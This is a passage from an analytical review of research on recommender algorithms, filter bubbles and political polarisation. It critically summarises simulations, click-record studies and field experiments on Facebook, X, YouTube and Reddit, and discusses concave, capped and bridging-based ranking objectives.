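More accurate recommenders had lower scores. On film data, a model that predicts a person's next choice from the order of recent ones scored 1.24, and random recommendations scored 1.35. But random recommendations don't depend on what a user does, so they should score 1. The explorers also had the highest activity setting, so they probably saw more categories by looking at more pages, and part of the score seems to measure this extra scrolling.

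Feng and colleagues also report that replacing up to 30 percent of a list with random items lowered the score slightly, and they conclude that mild randomness doesn't help. But the score is a ratio, so it can fall even when everyone sees more categories. If explorers see 12 categories and reliant users see 8, the score is 1.5. Adding four categories for everyone raises those counts to 16 and 12 but lowers the score to 1.33. Testing a system with people who want to leave their bubble is still a good idea, and a platform could try it with volunteers.

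### A modest share of algorithmic selection

Most social feeds mix posts from a person's network with posts an algorithm picks. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, write the mix of topics a person sees as

h = ρu + (1 − ρ)n,

where n is the mix her network supplies, u is the algorithm's estimate of her interests, and ρ is the algorithm's share. What she reposts then updates both u and what her followers see.

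In simulations with 18,076 users and 21 topics, the variety of what people reposted, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.57 with no algorithm. It peaked at 0.61 when the share chosen by the algorithm (ρ) was about 0.12, returned to 0.57 at about 0.35, and fell to 0.36 when the algorithm chose everything. With more reposting, the share at which variety returned to its no-algorithm level rose to about 0.52.

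This happens because two different lopsided mixes can balance each other. If a reader's friends share 80 percent politics and 20 percent science, and the algorithm picks the reverse based on her clicks, a feed that takes half from each is evenly split. If the algorithm picks 95 percent politics instead, any algorithmic selection narrows the feed. So the peak depends on people having interests that their friends don't supply.

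Wang and Chang fitted the model to reposts of messages by members of the US Congress from 2014 to 2018, and estimated that the algorithm's share on Twitter had reached about 0.50 by 2018. This estimate depends heavily on the model, which assumes that friends don't cluster by topic. Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, but that was also a presidential election year, and average reposts per user rose from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018. A user who reposts three messages can cover at most three topics, so more activity alone would raise measured variety. The gain at the peak is small, and the most useful result is probably the steep loss when the algorithm supplies nearly everything.

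### Caps on personalisation

A concave score still follows the reader's estimated interests, so it can drift with them. A cap on personalisation sets a limit that her own clicks can barely move. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, require that

(chance that a user sees a category) ≥ γ × (average chance over all users),

for every user and every category. At γ = 0 the platform can personalise fully, and at γ = 1 everybody gets the same mix.

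They chose this rule after rejecting a more obvious one, which keeps every user's mix within a fixed distance of the average. Suppose 80 percent of users want only left-wing posts, 20 percent want only right-wing posts, and the platform maximises total enjoyment.

| Rule | Right-wing posts shown to the left | Left-wing posts shown to the right |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 0% |
| Within 40 points of the average | 0% | 50% |
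| Floor with γ = 0.5 | 10% | 40% |

The distance rule changes only the minority's feed, while the floor changes both groups' feeds, though it still changes the minority's more.

A regulator could instead fix a minimum for each category, but would then have to decide how much fashion is worth compared with world events. The floor based on the average avoids that decision, and it requires no places for a category that nobody wants. But as Borgs and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't distinguish a minority opinion from a hate group, since both raise the average. It also weakens if everyone drifts the same way, because the average drifts with them. In their test with the film ratings of 58 people, the loss in enjoyment was small, but people tolerate a film in a genre they don't like more easily than an article they find offensive.

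### What the records show

The simulations agree that narrowing can happen. Records of real behaviour are less clear about how often it does.

*Measuring Online Filter Bubbles* (Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) analysed 106 million clicks recorded on the Indiana University network between 2006 and 2010. For equal numbers of clicks, people reached a narrower range of websites from social media than from search engines, and this was also true for news sites alone. It is unclear from the data whether friends or algorithms caused the difference, and the study measured the range of websites rather than viewpoints.

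Nguyen and others studied MovieLens in 2014. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study found that the films the site recommended and the films people rated both became less varied over time. According to Anwar and colleagues, the same study found that personalised recommendations weakened the filter bubble. The two accounts are compatible if people's choices narrow anyway but narrow less when they follow recommendations.

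Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) separated the effects of friends, the feed algorithm and people's own clicks on exposure to political news on Facebook. Nikolov and colleagues report that together these reduced exposure to challenging news by more than 25 percent for conservatives and close to 50 percent for liberals, compared with a random selection. Individual choices reduced it more than the algorithm did. Robertson and others similarly found that the news people clicked on in Google Search was more partisan than the news the results page showed them. The survey by Wang and colleagues finds mixed evidence across platforms, with some systematic reviews reporting that recommenders narrow exposure and others reporting that they preserve variety.

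In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) measured how readers' political positions and the ranking of articles affect clicks. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, two for each of five political positions, and clicked on one. When the order was random, people at the political extremes chose an article matching their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance, and centrists did so about twice as often as chance. Each article was also 1.09 times as likely to be clicked as the one just below it, so rank alone made the top article about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth.

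Then 1,534 people used lists that changed with earlier participants' clicks. One version ranked articles by everybody's clicks. The other used only clicks from people on the same side as the reader, and counted a click followed by a like or share 101 times as much as a plain click. People with extreme views like and share more, so the articles they favoured moved up the list.

| Average place of articles (1 is the top) | Far left | Centre | Far right |
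|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list | 6.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Personalised list, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Personalised list, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20 percent, and clicks on any article matching the reader's position rose by 13 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes at the same time, and used only three lists per topic and version. The shared list also put centrist articles near the top, so it wasn't balanced.

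In this experiment, people's own preferences shaped exposure more than the ranking did, which fits the Facebook findings. For political news, the best estimate is that friends and personal choice account for most of the narrowing, and ranking adds a smaller amount. This estimate may not apply to every platform. The Facebook data came from a feed of friends' posts, whereas some video apps let the algorithm choose nearly everything, and Spotify's randomised podcast test found that personalisation narrowed what each person played. Snapshot data also attribute each click to the person, although earlier recommendations may have helped form the habit behind it.

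### Handing over the controls

If people's choices matter this much, a platform could let them choose the feed directly. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested this with 102 Americans in late 2021. Each participant voted 30 articles up or down. Half could also see what the system had inferred about them and move sliders for their interest in each of 11 topics and for the political position of articles on that topic.

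Among participants with sliders, those whose feeds started out fairly or very extreme moved their feeds towards the centre by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2. Those with the least extreme feeds at the start moved theirs slightly away from it. Political variety fell by almost the same amount with sliders as without them, 0.17 compared with 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The design of the sliders partly explains why more moderate feeds weren't more varied. Each slider set an average position for a topic, so a reader who wanted to see both sides of the tax debate couldn't ask for that. Moving the slider to the centre could fill the feed with centrist articles. A second control for the spread of positions would fix this but would complicate the screen. The sample was also small, and a one-hour session can't show whether people would keep adjusting sliders for months.

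Participants without slider controls mostly agreed that their articles had been politically diverse, but agreed much less after Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of what they had read.

### Creators respond too

The discussion so far assumes a fixed supply of posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post also learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. The article is a commentary and does not measure this effect. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose half of 100 creators write careful explainers and half write angry posts, which get three times the views. If a tenth of the remaining explainer writers switch to angry posts each month, about 14 are left after a year.

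If creators respond to clicks by making more angry posts and fewer explainers, a re-ranker can't make up for the loss, because it only reorders existing posts. Even someone who never clicks on an angry post would find fewer explainers, so an experiment that changes one person's feed would miss the effect.

Diversity rules also create incentives for creators. If a feed gives more credit to a view it has hardly covered, a post about that view reaches more readers than another post on a crowded topic. Creators can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. For example, Mick advised X users not to publish three posts back to back, which helps prolific authors avoid the discount on repeated posts without making their writing more varied.

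## What more varied feeds do to people's views: field experiments

The evidence on narrowing concerns what people see and click. To learn whether a different feed changes what people think, researchers have to change the feeds of a randomly chosen group, leave the others alone and later ask everybody the same questions. They usually ask how warmly people feel towards each party's voters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between warmth towards one's own side and warmth towards the other. Other questions are about policies or news events, and a feed may change the answers to one kind but not the other.

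### More of the other side

In a 2018 paper, Christopher Bail and colleagues described an experiment with 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly. They paid a random group to spend a month following an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and commentators on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but this change could have been due to chance.

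Meta later let academics change real Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of what American users saw came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, although only a small part of it was political information or news. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. People whose feeds were changed saw more from sources on the other political side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed detectably.

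In a companion study, Andrew Guess and others gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

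*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments with 8,883 participants on an imitation of YouTube, where the researchers controlled every recommendation. In three of the experiments, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch a video about gun control or the minimum wage. The site then offered four real YouTube videos at a time, and participants chose what to watch next, up to five videos in all. One version of the site always offered two videos from each side of the issue, while the other offered three from the side of the video just watched and one from the opposite side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

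The slanted version changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it had no substantial effect on their policy opinions, their trust in the media or their feelings about the parties. The fourth experiment compared video sequences that grew more extreme with sequences that stayed at the same level of extremity, and found no substantial effect either. The researchers also assigned the first video at random, and it shifted moderates' attitudes, so the survey could detect persuasion.

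The paper also describes an experiment by other researchers, who nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes didn't detectably change.

### Less hostility

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted hostile posts instead of one-sided feeds. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their X feed to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts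 with at least four of these features, which made up 10.6 percent of what participants normally saw.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, three with normal feeds and seven with altered ones. In an experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

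| Change in hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 91% fewer | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| 23% more | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American polarisation. People in the first row also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and people in the second felt angrier and sadder, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Reposts, likes and time on X didn't change significantly. Because 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience, they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

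Removing 91 percent of the hostile posts and adding 23 percent had effects of about the same size. If each additional hostile post did less harm than the one before, the removal should have had a far larger effect, but the intervals are too wide to establish how harm changes with the number of hostile posts. The experiment also doesn't test variety, since a feed without hostile posts can still come entirely from one side.

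### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran the experiment behind the conservative shift on X mentioned earlier. In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 Americans in the main sample, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

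People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. An index of all these questions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ). Affective polarisation didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, even though this half of the study had three times as many people and could have detected a smaller effect.

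The likely reason is that people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. When people turn the algorithm off after years of using it, they still follow those accounts, so they still see much of the same content. That persistence limits what a legal right to a feed of followed accounts can achieve.

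The people who had already chosen the chronological feed may react differently. They were slightly older and more often had a college education. Adjusting for these didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control.

The experiment is strong evidence that X's feed affected opinions in 2023. It is weaker evidence about filter bubbles, because the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, rather than showing each person more of their own side.

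### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative feeds during and after the 2024 US election. They invited researchers to propose ranking algorithms, chose three with help from judges, and added two of their own. A browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Each person got one algorithm on all three platforms, or kept their normal feeds in a control group of 2,729.

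- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that automatic classifiers rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
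- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the topics the person usually saw. They made up at most 15 percent of a person's daily posts.

Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November election and in the week before the January inauguration. Across all five algorithms, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The index combines the warmth questions with questions about how comfortable people are with friends from each party. The warmth gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, fell by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it usually grows in two and a half years. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. The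 algorithms had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence.

This is modest evidence of a very small effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the index runs from about −0.050 to −0.003, and the 1.5-degree change alone is not significant at the 5 percent level. Stray and colleagues also preregistered ten main outcomes. After a strict correction for ten tests, the result on polarisation would no longer be significant, but a decline in people's reported experiences would be.

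The table shows each algorithm's results, with polarisation and experience in standard deviations and time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
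| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

All five estimates for polarisation are negative, but they are not independent because they share one control group. The differences between algorithms are also uncertain. The interval for Diverse Approval runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, which includes both zero and the estimate for Add News.

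The experience index covers whether people said that, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The paper suggests that negative news and surprising opinions can be unpleasant, and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones from accounts people valued. The second explanation is doubtful, because Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with ones from a central pool, and the index hardly changed for people who received it.

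In the paper's headline results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These figures nearly match the appendix's figures for the two bridging algorithms alone. Averaged over all five algorithms and weighted by group size, time fell by 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.11 on Reddit, and rose by 0.13 on X. The difference is probably because the statistical method compares people who started on the same date, and the other three algorithms started about a month later. The survey averages do reflect all five algorithms.

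An algorithm can reduce hostility without greatly reducing the time people spend on a platform, and may even increase time spent on X. But people in the study spent only about three minutes a day on X, and Diverse Approval reduced that by about a sixth.

### Posts that both sides like, and lists that cover both sides

Diverse Approval is an example of bridging-based ranking, which favours content that appeals to groups who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts, works similarly. In the experiment, a language model scored each candidate post from 1 to 5 on how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, then did the same for an average Democrat. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3. The system compared posts by the lower of their two scores and preferred posts for which this score was higher.

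The method scores each post separately, although its name suggests a diverse list. A list's value is the sum of its posts' scores, so a second post that makes the same point is worth as much as the first. The example below uses invented scores for four posts about the carbon tax.

| Post | Republicans | Democrats | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a case against the tax | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Q, a case for the tax | 2 | 5 | 2 |
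| R, a report on who would pay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| T, a similar report from another outlet | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If a feed has room for two posts, Diverse Approval shows R and T. It would never show P or Q, because neither scores at least 3 with both parties. A submodular alternative could add up each party's scores over the list, take the square root of each total and sum the two roots. R and T would score 2√6, or about 4.90, and P and Q would score 2√7, or about 5.29. The feed would therefore show P and Q, which cover both sides of the argument.

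Some of the experiment's rules did depend on the rest of the list. Diverse Approval inserted at most one post per source and removed duplicates, though R and T would pass both rules. Challenging Stereotypes alternated liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts. Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, but then matched the posts to each person's interests without preserving that balance.

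Bridging tends to show everyone material that neither side objects to, which could reduce hostility but might exclude a minority view that both sides dislike. Coverage can include that view, along with posts that one side finds offensive.

### No direct test of a concave objective

None of these experiments optimised a concave function of what a list contains. The closest is the experiment on an imitation of YouTube, where the researchers set the mix by hand. With four places, equal weights for both sides and equally relevant videos, a sum of square roots or logarithms gives two places to each side, as in the balanced version. For a viewer whose tastes split 70 to 30, the calibrated logarithm gives three places to the preferred side and one to the other, as in the slanted version. Different concave objectives could therefore have produced the two mixes, and the choice between them had no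 substantial effect on attitudes over one session.

The algorithm that Gauthier and colleagues tested probably included a submodular rule, since the code Twitter had released a few months earlier contained the discount for repeated authors. But the experiment switched the whole algorithm on or off, so it can't show what that discount contributed.

The experiments give little reason to expect that spreading a feed evenly over viewpoints will change attitudes much. Reducing hostility has worked better so far. A function that only counts viewpoints gives a high score to the first post from the other side even if that post is an insult, so a designer who wants to lower affective polarisation has to deal with tone separately.

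The simplest way to limit hostile posts is to remove them and then choose greedily from the rest, which preserves the greedy algorithm's guarantee. The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each hostile post, but the score could then fall as posts are added, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The civic argument for variety is that it informs people, so the argument can hold even if their attitudes don't change. But Add News didn't raise people's scores on a quiz on telling real headlines from false ones, so the claim that variety informs people also needs evidence.

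### When opposing views repel

Bail's result suggests the stronger objection that a varied feed could increase polarisation. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, models what would happen if distant opinions pushed people away. Each simulated person has an opinion between −1 and 1. Opinions less than 0.3 from their own attract them, those between 0.3 and 0.9 away have no effect, and those further away repel them. People also meet others nearby, and time on the platform replaces some of that contact.

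The simulation compares three platforms. One ignores opinions when choosing what to show, one prefers opinions close to the reader's, and one prefers opinions about 0.8 away, to provoke a reaction. The average distance from the centre ended at about 1.00 on the neutral platform, 0.95 on the provocative one and 0.79 on the similarity-based one. When the simulation left out repulsion, the neutral platform reduced fragmentation and the similarity-based one preserved echo chambers.

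The reason is clearest once people have split into two equal groups, with opinions at y and −y. If the groups are at least 0.9 apart, they separate at the rate

change in y = 2 × α × λ × η × p × y,

where α is the overall speed of influence, λ is the share of attention that goes to the platform, η is the strength of repulsion, and p is the share of posts that come from the other group. On the neutral platform, p is one half. On the similarity-based platform in the simulation, p is 1.8 percent when the groups are at 0.5 and −0.5, so they separate about 28 times more slowly.

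A concave function with equal weights for the two groups would also fill half the feed with posts from the other group. If the model were right about repulsion, such a feed would drive people apart as quickly as the neutral platform does. The range objective would be worse for many readers because it favours extreme articles. A function that favours moderate articles from the other side would do less harm, since a reader at −0.5 would be repelled only by articles at 0.4 or beyond.

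Araújo presents the repulsion as a contested assumption. Studies that follow social networks over time support it, but controlled laboratory experiments find little sign of it. The field evidence is also mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail's result with Ro'ee Levy's two-month experiment on Facebook, in which exposure to opposing news reduced affective polarisation. Stray and colleagues put the effect at about 1 degree on the warmth scale.

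Both results can be right. Bail measured opinions on policy, while Levy's result concerns feelings about the other party. The sources also differed, since Bail's account reposted politicians and commentators as well as the media, and Levy used news outlets. Cutting like-minded content on Facebook increased exposure to the other side for three months without detectable backlash. Repulsion is therefore a risk with some kinds of content, but current evidence doesn't show that it is the usual response to a varied feed.

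### Short, late and partial treatments

A common objection to the null results is that the experiments were brief, while a filter bubble would form over years. This is a fair criticism of a 23-minute session, and the researchers who built the imitation of YouTube say they can't rule out long-term effects. It is less convincing against the Meta studies, which lasted three months. Stray and colleagues argue that people usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so their six-month study probably measured the effect after people had adjusted. That effect was no larger than the one Piccardi's team found after a week of altered feeds, though the two studies changed different things.

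The objection that these experiments came too late is harder to dismiss. All the participants were adults with established opinions, and most had used ranked feeds for years. The results on X show that an early effect can persist after the algorithm is removed. Diversifying these people's feeds now can't show what they would believe if their feeds had always been varied. A theory about lifelong exposure is almost impossible to test by experiment, but platforms could come closer by randomly assigning new users to different feeds from the day they join.

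The treatments were also partial. The browser extensions couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, although Meta's experiments did reach phones and still found no effect on people's views. Everyone else's feeds stayed the same, so participants' friends went on sharing the same posts and creators had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its algorithm for everybody, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

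Finally, small effects are hard to detect. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study, acknowledge practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. Suppose a concave objective reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, the average for the five algorithms in the challenge. With the same precision as the challenge, a test of this one objective would need about 14,000 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Stray's team screened more than 250,000 people to find its 9,386 participants.
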